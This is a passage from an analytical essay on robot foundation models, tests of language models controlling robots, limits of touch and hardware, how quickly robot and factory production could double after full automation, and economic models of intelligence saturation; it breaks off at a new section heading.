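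The humanoid maker Figure is relying on a large dataset of recorded human behaviour called Index, which gains about 35 minutes of material every second, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. At that speed, Index would reach 100,000 years of recordings in just under 50 years, or in about five years at ten times the speed. But recordings of people don't include motor commands, so an hour of them is presumably less useful than an hour of robot data.

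Robots also probably don't need 100,000 years of data. No plumber has more than a few decades of experience, and by Erdil's argument very little of a plumber's skill is genetic, so a good enough learner could manage with as much data as a person gets. Goldberg's gap reflects how inefficiently today's methods learn as well as how little data exists. If Cotra is right that automated research will produce AI that learns from far less data, most of the gap will disappear without anyone collecting the missing data.

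Robot models also get less computing power than language models. *CogACT2* (2026) compares robot models with about 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. OpenAI's GPT-3 already had 175 billion in 2020. Companies can fix this by buying more computing power, and Figure has committed $3.5 billion to computing power for training its models. But small models react faster, which gives companies a reason to keep robot models small.

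### Thirty unfamiliar homes

A robot foundation model is a large neural network trained on many robot tasks and meant to control different machines in new situations. New situations are the hardest part of this. *CogACT2* reports how often such models succeed in simulated tests, both in tidy scenes and in scenes with random changes. When trained only on tidy scenes, a well-known model, π0.5, succeeded 73% of the time in tidy scenes and 48% in altered ones. Another, Fast-WAM, fell from 78% to 2%.

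Models also trained on altered scenes lost almost no performance, and the best succeeded about 94% of the time in both conditions. This training helps when developers can predict which changes a robot will meet, but it helps less in an unfamiliar house, where they can't.

In September 2026, Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, where humanoid robots tried to tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels. Salvador (2026) reported in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that the robots completed 56% of the trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without Index.

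A tidying trial counted as a success only if the robot put away all 13 to 15 toys, and a trial failed if a person stepped in even once for safety. 腾讯科技 explains that the robots had practised all three chores elsewhere. Only the homes and the objects in them were new, so the test shows that a robot can do a chore it knows in a new home, but not that it can learn a new chore.

Counting only fully completed tasks makes progress look more dramatic than it is. A robot that puts away each toy correctly 84% of the time will clear a room of 14 toys about 9% of the time. Raising the success rate per toy to 96% raises the rate for the whole room to 56%, but clearing 99% of rooms would require a success rate of 99.93% per toy. This assumes that each toy is independent and that the robot gets no second chance, although in Figure's video the robot missed a toy and tried again from another angle. The calculation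 still helps explain why robots look impressive in videos long before they can work unsupervised.

The robots were also slow at some chores. Tidying a room took about a minute and a half, but folding four towels took more than five minutes, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). A person might fold four towels in a minute.

极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that others in the industry say Helix 2.5 can't generalise. Figure also ran the test itself. Even so, the comparison between 56% and 9% is informative, because the two models had the same design and practice at the chores and differed only in whether they had learned from Index. It suggests that recordings of people are more useful for training robots than Goldberg expected, at least if a company collects them for that purpose.

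Google DeepMind's latest model, Gemini Robotics 2, can control a robot's whole body, but Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'* reports that Google trained it specifically for every task in its demonstration video. Google DeepMind (2026) measures whether the system can recognise when it is uncertain and ask a person for help. This would be useful in a factory, but people would still be doing whatever the robot can't, as Lee predicts.

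### Language models at the controls

Until recently, it seemed likely that robots would need their own AI models. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, and an employee connected it to a cheap robot arm with paintbrushes. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how Astra painted the Golden Gate Bridge from a reference picture, with an "astonishingly good" result after five iterations.

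*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports controlled tests in which GPT-6 Astra directed a two-armed robot's movements using images from its cameras. On a test that required selecting the right object, Astra succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When it had to choose from ready-made movements by their text descriptions, it succeeded only 25% of the time on a simpler test. Astra seems to have been much better at working out its own movements than at using ones people had prepared.

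The robotics company XDOF has a harder set of 16 tasks for two-armed robots, each repeated 30 times. GPT-6 Astra averaged 19.6%. Two months later its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 41.2%, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first AI to tie a knot or spread out a T-shirt on these tests. Earlier models had failed at the T-shirt task in all 143 valid attempts.

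Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many such tests into one index. General language models now rank first and second on it, ahead of every model built for robots. The index measures the odds that one model will outscore another on the same test. The best model's odds against π0, the leader in October 2024, doubled about every five months for two years. Since September 2026 they have doubled about every five weeks.

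On the hardest real-robot tasks, the best language model still succeeds only one time in ten. Each success takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in computing. Playground calculates that after another year of progress at the recent pace, the model would succeed nine times in ten, in about three minutes and for about $12. At the slower two-year pace, it would succeed about a quarter of the time.

The fast projection depends on only three months of data, and most of the jump came from two models released eight days apart. The projected cost falls only because the model fails less often, which implies that each attempt still takes about three minutes and costs about $12. That is over $200 an hour, compared with $30 for Binder's human worker. Even at 90% success, the model would be too expensive for most jobs unless computing got several times cheaper or the model used less of it.

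The reason the language models improved matters a great deal. Binder expects AI that can do all remote work to be able to operate robots too, without separate training. Playground provides some evidence for this. Across 21 language models, those better at coding are usually also better at controlling robots, with a rank correlation of 0.81. But GPT-6.2 Astra scores 382 points higher at robot control than its coding scores predict, which corresponds to about nine times the odds of winning a comparison. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon improved a lot over its predecessor at coding but only slightly at robot control. Playground suggests that some companies now train their models specifically to use robots, although its results can't confirm this. If so, an AI could become superhuman at office work and remain mediocre with robots because its owner had never trained it to use them.

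Planning is much easier than handling objects for AI models that can interpret images. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten such models in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* OpenAI's Astra completed 80% of the planning tasks, such as working out the steps of a household chore, but only 42% of the tasks that involved controlling a robot's arm or gripper. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did best on the control tasks, completing 48%.

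The models often got the first steps right and then failed. They lost their grip on an object, moved the gripper precisely without picking anything up, or aimed for the outside of a sink when the object belonged in the basin. Some stopped before finishing. Extra thinking did not reliably help, because models that reviewed their own work sometimes changed correct answers to wrong ones. The failures were largely of perception and judgement, so they fit Cotra's diagnosis better than Lee's.

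### Reaction time and touch

Language models are too slow for much physical work. Robot makers get around this by dividing the work between networks. Figure's *Helix* describes a system in which a slow network processes the goal while a fast one adjusts the robot's movements 200 times a second. The fast network could make 80 adjustments in the 0.4 seconds it takes a cup to fall off a table.

Fast control doesn't need expensive hardware either. *TurboVLA* (2026) presents a model that runs on a single consumer graphics card, makes 32 decisions a second and succeeded in 98% of 2,000 trials on one standard set of tasks. A smarter but slower AI could give instructions to a model like this, much as Binder suggests. Reaction time therefore looks like a problem that better AI can solve, and to some extent already has.

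Touch is harder. Brooks describes two videos from a Swedish laboratory in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, after researchers have numbed her fingertips, she fumbles, fails to pick up a match from the table, and takes four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks says that nobody has built anything close to this for a robot, even in a laboratory.

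Brooks also thinks machine learning worked so well for speech, images and text because engineers already knew how to record and transmit these signals in a form that kept what people needed to understand them. Telephone companies, for example, had spent decades finding out which parts of a voice a listener can do without. Nobody has ever recorded touch and played it back. Brooks therefore thinks that companies training robots on video alone are collecting the wrong data, and that more of it won't help.

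One of his readers pointed out that sceptics used to think, similarly, that a machine could never master language without experiencing the things that words refer to, and then language models did it with text alone. Vision might likewise be enough for robots. Clara Collier mentioned another possibility in the debate between Cotra and Lee. Self-driving cars use lasers and radar to make up for poor vision, so robots might use sensors that people don't have to make up for a poor sense of touch.

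Robot makers are also adding touch. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid with touch sensors in its fingertips and cameras in its palms. This partly addresses Brooks's earlier criticism of the company for relying on video. But making beds and folding towels are poor tests of touch. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who says a robot can fold a towel with a simple pinch, one to three centimetres of precision and no feeling in its fingers, because it can see whether it has hold of the cloth. Holson has proposed harder challenges that any eight-year-old could manage, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out or cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand.

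### Bad brains or bad bodies

A fair way to separate the limits of a robot's hardware from the limits of its control is to keep the same robot and change what controls it. XDOF, Toropov and Figure all did this, and the success rate at least doubled each time. 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026) confirms that Figure's hardware was the same. Existing robot hardware can evidently do much more than its software has allowed.

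Teleoperation goes further by putting a person in control of the robot. A skilled operator has better judgement than any current robot model, and any task the operator can do through the robot is one its body can do. Developers train many robot models on recordings of operators, so a person has already done those tasks with the same machine, and when a trained model drops the towel, the cause is probably not the body.

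Binder adds that people have used remote control to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Amputees with split hooks similarly combine a human brain with a very crude hand. Together, these examples are strong evidence that good control can make up for simple hardware in many kinds of work.

They don't show how quickly that work gets done. Binder acknowledges that remote control was worthwhile only where a person couldn't be present. That may be because a firm that still pays an operator saves no labour. But if operators could work through robots as fast as they do by hand, far more warehouses in expensive cities would presumably hire operators in countries where wages are lower.

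People with numbed fingertips also have a good brain and a worse hand, so their slowdown gives a rough idea of the penalty. Suppose a robot with perfect software takes four times as long as a person. If it works around the clock and the person works eight hours, it does three-quarters as much each day. Binder's $30,000 robot would then pay for itself in about 24 weeks instead of six, still a very good investment. So slow hands alone would not keep robots out of work, provided the robots can do the job at all. Brooks doubts that they can. When a reader suggested half-speed robots could still be useful, he replied that his argument was not about speed and that robots trained by current methods won't learn the tasks.

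Teleoperation can also make a robot's body look less capable than it is. According to Holson, operators have no sense of touch, feel almost no force, and can do little with the robot's fingers except open and close them. An AI connected directly to the sensors and motors would not have to work through a headset or joystick, so it might manage tasks that no human operator can.

Software can even replace parts of a robot's body. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot, because it balances by pumping energy into stiff legs, which can hit someone very hard if it falls. Small humanoids seem safe, but mass grows with the cube of height, so a robot twice as tall weighs eight times as much and needs at least eight times the energy. Human legs avoid much of this problem because they are springy. A commenter who appears to work for Agility Robotics replied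 that early versions of its robots had fibreglass springs, but the company can now imitate springiness with motors and control software. The commenter expected a robot to be able to work safely among people in factories within 24 months.

Better control does least for durability. A robot hand that can thread a needle under an operator's control may still wear out within a year. According to Brooks, nobody has built jointed robot fingers that are robust, strong and long-lasting enough for industrial use. Most factory robots still use suction cups or two parallel fingers, a design from the 1960s. Better control would reduce collisions and might make fingers last longer, and a superhuman AI engineer might design better ones, but someone would still have to test how long they last. Running a hand continuously for 10,000 hours takes almost 14 months, even if 100 hands are tested at once. Engineers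 can shorten such tests by overloading the parts, but they then have to check that the parts fail in the same way as in normal use.

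## How fast robots and factories could multiply

A software update can improve every robot of the same model overnight, but each additional robot has to be manufactured. Even if AI learned to do all manual work tomorrow, people would still do much of it until manufacturers had made enough robots. How long that takes depends mostly on the doubling time, the period in which the number of robots, or the number made per year, doubles.

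Manufacturers seem likely to ship about 50,000 humanoids in 2026. Reaching 10 million a year would require a 200-fold increase, or about 7.6 doublings. Counting from the end of 2026, that would take 3.8 years (until late 2030) if shipments doubled every six months, 7.6 years (until mid-2034) if they doubled every year, and 23 years (until the end of 2049) if they doubled every three years.

Even making 10 million robots a year would not immediately end human factory work. If each robot worked around the clock, replacing three workers on separate shifts, one year's output would do the work of 30 million people, about one in eleven of the world's manufacturing employees.

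### A boom run by people

In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated how quickly production could grow if robots suddenly became good enough to do most manual tasks. It assumed that ordinary human engineers, managers and workers run the factories, and it left out robots that build other robots. The estimate therefore covers the start of a boom, before any industrial explosion.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 | Possible yearly output by the end of 2030, after a surge in demand |
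|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million clearly achievable, 5–10 million plausible |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million clearly achievable, 8–15 million likely |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | no estimate |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years | 150–600 million, from historical comparisons alone |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million achievable, 300–500 million ambitious |

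The humanoid trend is the fastest in the table but also the least reliable, because it starts from so few robots. If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 75 million a year by 2031, which Epoch AI considers very speculative. Epoch AI trusts the quadruped trend more, because customers already use quadrupeds for inspection and security, and Chinese manufacturers sell basic models for about $1,600. Humanoid growth may already be slowing a little, since an increase from 16,000 in 2025 to 50,000 in 2026 would mean a doubling time of about seven months.

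Epoch AI looked at wars to see how much a sudden surge in demand can speed up production growth. American fighter plane production grew 1.25-fold a year before mobilisation for the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. Growth in tank production rose from 2.57-fold to 4.47-fold a year in the United States, and from 1.32-fold to 1.91-fold in the Soviet Union. In the most comparable cases, the yearly multiplier rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. The same acceleration today would give quadruped robots a doubling time of five to eight months, and older types of robot 10 to 16 months.

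That range leaves out the extremes. The United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, with output growing 4.65-fold a year. At the other end, the war in Ukraine raised the worldwide growth of small piloted drones only from 1.11-fold to 1.32-fold a year. Robots that could replace most manual workers would be worth far more than any of these products, which could speed up their production, but a wartime government can also order a car company to make tanks.

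Epoch AI then imagines that the surge in demand comes at the end of 2027, when manufacturers might be making 200,000 humanoids a year. They would spend much of 2028 building factories. Building a factory in China takes six to nine months at best and usually 10 to 12, while in most Western countries it takes two years or more. Converting an existing car plant is quicker in the West, taking six to ten months in the United States.

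Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the plants would take roughly 40,000 workers, and running them would take another 40,000 to 120,000. Those are small numbers for an industry of that size, though they don't include the workers who make the parts.

Of those parts, precision reducers set the tightest limit. A precision reducer is a set of gears between a motor and a joint that turns fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. The basic humanoid in Epoch AI's calculation needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, which is enough for about 500,000 humanoids if no other buyer gets any.

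Musk's target of a million Optimus robots a year would take twice the world's current supply of reducers. Tesla's design also has roughly 50 actuators in each hand. Epoch AI thinks that hands this complex could triple the number of reducers per robot, so the current supply would be enough for only about 170,000 robots a year. The better hands that Lee and Brooks want would make humanoids slower to multiply, at least at first.

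Suppliers can expand, because reducers need far less precise manufacturing than chips do. Epoch AI expects output to reach at least four times today's level by 2030 on current plans, and considers a 10-fold to 30-fold increase plausible if demand surges. That increase would be enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. For production to exceed 15 million, things would have to go unusually well, and the robots would probably need simpler hands.

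Starting from 200,000 robots a year at the end of 2027, production would have to double every 9 to 12 months to reach the range that Epoch AI calls clearly achievable, and every 6 to 8 months to reach the plausible range. So the middle case in the example, one doubling a year, requires robots that many customers want to buy, but not superhuman AI or robots that make robots.

### How long machines take to pay for themselves

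In the Forethought note, Davidson and Hadshar estimate how long the number of robots would take to double once robots do the building themselves. They assume today's physical technology and plentiful AI to run it. Both of their methods give a doubling time of about a year, but only after large adjustments.

The first method compares the value of factories with the value of what they produce. A $1 billion factory that makes $1 billion worth of new equipment a year can reproduce itself in a year. American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. Dividing 5.4 by 2.6 gives a reproduction time of about two years.

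The note contains two slips. Its table prints the fraction upside down, as value added divided by capital, which gives a yearly growth rate of about 0.5 instead of a number of years. Its text also gives both amounts in billions, but official data in FRED, an American central bank database, show that they must be in trillions. The *Gross Domestic Product* series for manufacturing shows $2.68 trillion in 2022. *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* puts all private fixed assets other than housing at $33.7 trillion, so $5.4 trillion is a believable share for manufacturing, while $5.4 billion is far too small. Neither slip affects the result, because the units cancel and the two-year figure comes from dividing capital by value added.

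Davidson and Hadshar note that human labour accounts for very roughly half the cost of producing physical capital. This fits FRED's *Compensation of employees*, which shows manufacturing pay of $1.25 trillion in 2022, or 47% of value added. If robots cost as much as the workers they replaced, only about $1.4 trillion a year would be left for new equipment, and doubling would take almost four years. They expect robots to cost less, and think running factories day and night would more than make up for the cost. They then assume that superhuman management would cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less. Nobody has tested this assumption, and without it their estimate would stay at about two years.

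The simple division also ignores that new machines can start making more machines before the original ones have produced output equal to their own value. With continuous reinvestment, the doubling time would fall from two years to about 1.4. But some of the output has to replace worn-out equipment. Many factories make food or clothing and can't easily make machine tools, and all of them rely on mines and power stations that the $5.4 trillion doesn't include.

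The second method asks how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three shifts a day and was twice as productive would do work worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in 100,000/240,000 of a year, or about five months. The Forethought table also inverts this fraction.

Davidson and Hadshar explain that five months is too short for a doubling time. The price of a robot includes only a small share of the factory's cost, because the owner expects to use the factory for perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, somebody would have to pay for a whole new factory within the year, which would make that part of the price ten times higher. Doubling in five months would also mean building factories in weeks. Both problems become manageable with a doubling time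 of around two years. Cheap AI engineers could then halve the cost of a robot, so Davidson and Hadshar again estimate a year or less, though they trust this method less than the first.

The paper's main text puts the initial doubling time "on the order of a year", but its appendix ends with "a few years". In the humanoid example, a doubling time of three years instead of one means a delay of 15 years. For comparison, the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

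Robots could multiply faster as manufacturers gained experience. From cost records in other industries, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate itself doubled. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, the first three would take a year each, the next three six months each, and so on. Humanoid production would then reach 10 million a year in 4.9 years, instead of 7.6 if every doubling took a year.

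They also extend this pattern to about 100 trillion robots, the most that sunlight could power. The doubling time would then be a few days in their cautious case, a few hours in the middle case and less than a second in the aggressive case. No factory can copy itself in less than a second, so the pattern must break down at some unknown point well before that.

### An economy that copies itself

Binder's $30,000 robot pays for itself in six weeks, but the whole economy can't double that fast, because it would also need new power stations, which have to be built first. His method is designed to include them.

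It treats each industry as a recipe. Making a dollar's worth of machinery uses up a certain amount of steel and electricity and requires a stock of buildings and machine tools, which slowly wear out. The US government records these recipes for about 400 industries in input-output tables. Wassily Leontief, who developed the method in the 1930s, used it in 1945 to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950. Binder writes that he was right to within a couple of percentage points.

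The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts, Binder writes down where each industry's output goes. If the economy reinvests everything, the accounts are

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Here *x* lists the output of every industry. *Ax* is what the industries use up in production, *Dx* replaces worn-out equipment, and *gBx* is the new equipment they need to grow at the rate *g*. At the maximum rate, all industries grow at the same pace, because machinery would soon run short of steel if steel production fell behind. Binder replaces the workers in each recipe with robots and computers and solves for *g*.

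The table converts his growth rates into doubling times. Each row adds a complication to the one above.

| What the model includes | Factories run as they do now | Factories run day and night, with normal stops | Factories never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | 15 months | 11 months | 7 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 16 months | 12 months | 7 months |
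| Construction and delivery delays | 18 months | 14 months | 9 months |
| People consume part of the output | 36 months | 26 months | 15 months |

Binder estimates that output could double about once a year, in well under two years with construction delays, and every 20 months if people reinvested half of it. These estimates assume no new technology beyond the AI itself. At the 1.8% growth rate recorded over the year to mid-2026 in ALFRED's *Real Value Added by Industry*, American manufacturing output would take about 40 years to double. Binder attributes this slower growth mainly to people consuming about four-fifths of what the economy produces. Investing more in factories would be pointless without extra workers to staff them.

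The price of robots has little effect on the doubling time. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the doubling time with day-and-night operation would rise only from 11 months to 18. Consumption has the largest effect in the table, and it depends on what people decide to do with the output.

New production methods could speed up growth. In a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates a doubling time of four to eight months if factories drop everything that exists only for human workers, such as offices, and use cheaper machines that wear out sooner. Some methods from 1947 would become attractive again because they used more labour and less equipment. But the estimate assumes that AI removes all regulatory delays and builds as fast as anyone ever has.

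Construction delays also matter more as growth gets faster. Suppose that machines could double their number in eight months if new ones started work immediately. With a six-month delay before each new machine can start, doubling would take 12 months. Machines four times as productive would double in two months without the delay, but in five months with it. Better engineering therefore soon stops speeding up growth much unless it also shortens the delay.

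### Starting from today's economy

Binder's one-year figure is for an economy that already consists mostly of the industries needed for the fastest growth. To match the fastest-growing mix, the American economy would have to raise machinery from about 1% of its output to 17%, and construction from about 5% to 20%.

The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how long the change would take if full automation became possible today and nobody's consumption fell. Machinery and metals would double within months because the country makes so little of them now. Electricity and other utilities would be the slowest because they are already a large part of the economy and power plants need a lot of equipment.

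With half of output reinvested and factories running day and night, energy production would take 4.3 years to double if new equipment took half a year to come into use. The next doubling would take 2.3 years. If the delay were a full year, the first doubling would take 5.8 years. Scrapping houses and shops for their materials would save a few months at most.

The number of robots would pass 20 million in about the fourth year and reach the hundreds of millions by the eighth. Binder compares this with Epoch AI's estimate of 5 to 15 million humanoids a year if demand surged, and finds the two broadly similar. The processes differ, though, because Epoch AI's factories have human staff and Binder's model starts with full automation.

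Much of the apparent disagreement among the estimates comes from counting different things. The number of humanoid robots can double twice a year because there are few of them and a company can rent space in an existing factory and buy parts from existing suppliers. Once robots are a large industry, their makers need more gear reducers, then more factories, and eventually more power stations. The doubling time for robots must then move towards that of the surrounding economy.

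The methods also miss different problems. Epoch AI counts individual parts, so it finds the shortage of reducers. Binder's tables include reducers in a broad category of machinery that looks easy to expand, so the shortage doesn't show up. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suspected a similar problem with advanced chips. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment the economy would need, but conceded that a larger sector could hide a bottleneck. Epoch AI, however, has no estimate of how much electricity the rest of the economy could supply.

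Lee's pace of one doubling every 9 to 18 months, once a good prototype exists, roughly matches Epoch AI's more cautious range and most of Binder's table. Faster factories would do little to shorten the wait for that prototype, unless having many mediocre robots at work helped engineers design a good one.

### What could slow the doublings

Electricity is the clearest physical constraint. Oil would largely run out by the time the economy had grown fourfold, after only two doublings, and burning enough coal to replace it would badly damage the climate. *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore includes scenarios that run entirely on other energy sources. The doubling time would be about 17 months with nuclear power and about 18 with solar power and four hours of battery storage, compared with 11 for fossil fuels before they become scarcer. One reader objected that four hours of storage is not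 nearly enough, and Binder agreed, so doubling would probably take longer with solar power. Still, a power shortage looks more likely to lengthen the doubling time from one year to two than to ten.

Permits are harder to model. According to Forethought's description of a podcast interview with Binder, output would double roughly every year even under heavy regulation. Based on his tables, the economy could still double in about 18 months if buildings took two years on average to become useful and equipment took six months. That estimate doesn't account for consumption or for resources becoming scarcer. Companies could also apply for permits years ahead.

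At one doubling a year, a company planning five years ahead would have to seek approval for 32 times as many factories as it has today. Officials and neighbours might accept the first few and refuse the rest, and the model can't account for refusals by treating them as an average delay.

Factory building can speed up under ordinary rules, at least for a while, as it recently did in the United States. According to FRED's *Real Private Fixed Investment*, spending on factory construction, adjusted for inflation, grew by 24% in 2022, 52% in 2023 and 17% in 2024, more than doubling in three years. It then fell by 8% in 2025. An industrial explosion would need the boom to continue for a decade and spread to power plants and mines. It would also need the factories themselves to multiply, as well as annual spending on their construction.

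Mining makes up about 1% of output, so it can become much more expensive without slowing everything else. Binder expects copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines to need two to three times as much equipment for the same output as companies turn to poorer deposits. Together with smaller increases for iron and other ores, this would lengthen the doubling time by about a week. Rarer metals could be a bigger problem. One reader calculated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from ordinary rock would cost more than the entire economy produces. Electronics makers use gold, though they would use less as the price rose.

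Some tasks may take longer to automate than others. Binder thinks 20-fold growth is possible while people still do one task in 20. That is 4.3 doublings, so at one doubling a year engineers would have a little over four years to automate the remaining tasks. The margin is smaller for Lee's scattered sites. If a million attendants looked after remote mines and substations and the number of sites doubled every year, the economy would need 32 million attendants after five years. Growth would then slow to the rate at which companies could persuade people to move there or redesign the sites to need fewer attendants.

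Another objection is that nobody would want so much output, and one reader asked who would buy a car every other day. Binder calculates that raising everyone in the world to the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so ordinary wants could absorb at least the first three doublings. After that, demand might have to come from governments competing for power, or from owners who wanted to build more factories for their own sake.

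Political refusal could stop the process, and the growth models can't be used to estimate how likely that is. A forum member who reposted Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is. This is a fair criticism of the input-output calculations, which assume full automation and a planner who directs investment towards growth.

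Binder argues that refusal would fail because of competition. If two equal economies could both grow at his maximum rate, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would be about twice as large after two years. Governments would notice, especially because of the military consequences. Stopping the process would also require nearly everyone to cooperate. In a simplified model in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, investing only 0.1% of American GDP a year in an automated sector would still double the country's total output in about 12 years, compared with five years at 13%.

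But that model assumes that the investors can buy whatever they need. If a country welcomed robots but its suppliers refused to sell it chips, reducers or machine tools, it would have to develop those industries first and might wait years for its first doubling. Governments could also agree to slow growth without stopping it. The cap in *AI 2040*, one doubling a year, would hardly constrain the economy in Binder's basic model, which can barely grow faster than that with today's methods. To give people more time to adjust, governments would have to choose a much lower limit and be able to count one another's factories.

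## How far scarce physical inputs limit abundant intelligence

Until robots and factories have multiplied, even a superhuman AI has to work through existing machines, buildings and workers. In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), the neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the labour economist Ioana Marinescu model how much such an AI could add. They use the term "intelligence saturation" to mean that extra intelligence helps less and less when the body stays the same. In a shorter article, *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, they give the example of a baseball batter with an infinitely powerful brain, who would still miss some balls because some are out of reach and others move too fast.

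### The production function

The model splits the economy into two sectors. The intelligence sector covers everything people can do virtually. The physical sector covers work that needs a body on the spot, including surgery and classroom teaching. Kording and Marinescu estimate that the price of having AI do a given task halves about every six months. By comparison, the stock of machines and buildings in the United States has grown by about 3.4% a year, and the population by less than 1%. Total output is

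Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where ^ means "to the power of". *Y* is the economy's output, *P* is what the physical sector produces, and *I* is what the intelligence sector produces. The weight *τ* (tau), between 0 and 1, measures the importance of the physical sector. The parameter *ρ* (rho), which is below 1, sets how easily one sector's output can replace the other's. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, *σ* = 1/(1 − *ρ*). *P* in turn depends on physical capital and workers, and *I* on AI and workers. Workers can move freely between the two sectors.

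Suppose that the sectors have equal weights and the elasticity is one half, so *ρ* is −1. The formula becomes

Y = 1 / (0.5/P + 0.5/I)

If *P* stays at 1, the term 0.5/*P* stays at 0.5. Increasing *I* can only shrink the other term towards zero, so output can never exceed 1/0.5, or 2. The table compares this case with two higher elasticities.

| Intelligence, *I* (with *P* = 1) | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Output, elasticity 1 | Output, elasticity 2 |
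|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |

The ceiling disappears once the elasticity reaches one. At exactly one, output is the square root of *P* × *I*, which grows without limit, though much more slowly than intelligence does. Above one, the formula allows output without any physical inputs. With an elasticity of two and *P* at zero, output is still *I*/4, which can't be right, because people need food. An elasticity above one might describe moderate changes well, but it can't hold at that extreme.

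Intelligence saturation is compatible with an enormous boom, because the ceiling on output can be very high. Kording and Marinescu's main simulations use an elasticity of 0.6 and give the physical sector a weight of only 0.2. If *P* and *I* both start at 1, output can grow about 11-fold with no increase in *P*, which is roughly the gain that Forethought expects from AI-directed human labour. Kording and Marinescu chose the weight to illustrate a pattern in wages rather than estimating it from data.

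### Evidence on the elasticity

Nobody has directly measured how easily intelligence can replace physical output. Kording and Marinescu take their value of 0.6 from studies of how easily American manufacturers replace workers with capital, reasoning that capital resembles the physical input and labour resembles intelligence. The match is loose because factory workers do physical as well as mental work.

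*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives more evidence for a low elasticity. Surveys of research on capital and labour typically find a median estimate of around 0.5. Jones and Tonetti also note that a chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to owners of computing equipment fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. Businesses used far more computing, but its price fell so much that they spent a smaller share of their income on it, as an elasticity below one predicts.

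The evidence for a high elasticity comes mostly from the pandemic. Epoch AI notes that about a third of American workers switched to remote work in 2020, while GDP fell by only about 9%, partly because millions of others stopped working. Fitting the production function to these data gives an elasticity of 12.9, which Epoch AI advises taking "with a huge grain of salt". A second approach uses skilled and unskilled labour as stand-ins for remote and in-person work. A review of 682 estimates found that most lay between 1 and 3, and that the true value might be nearer 4 after allowing for unpublished studies.

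The pandemic is weak evidence on whether office work can replace physical work. Accountants who worked from home were still doing accounts, and nurses and lorry drivers kept going to work. Epoch AI acknowledges that many people may already have had jobs they could do from home. A test would have required the lorry drivers to stay at home too. A low elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of work therefore seems more plausible for the economy as it is now, although over decades people might redesign products and services to need less physical work.

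In Epoch AI's pessimistic case, with an elasticity of 0.5, American output would still roughly double if AI did all remote work and half of the people it displaced moved to in-person jobs. If this happened over a decade, output would grow by more than 7% a year. With an elasticity of 10, output would grow more than tenfold.

Even with a low elasticity, the economy could grow slowly or quickly before it nears the ceiling. Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.5 and find that faster automation adds only 4% to output by 2040. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), which Charles Jones co-wrote with Korinek and others, also uses 0.5, but in its most extreme scenario AI adds 32% by 2030. The main difference is the assumed pace of automation. Jones and Tonetti infer the pace from the past, partly by asking ChatGPT what share of each industry's work was done by machines at different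 dates, and warn that their numbers will change. The extreme scenario assumes AI will do almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030.

### Pay while robots lag

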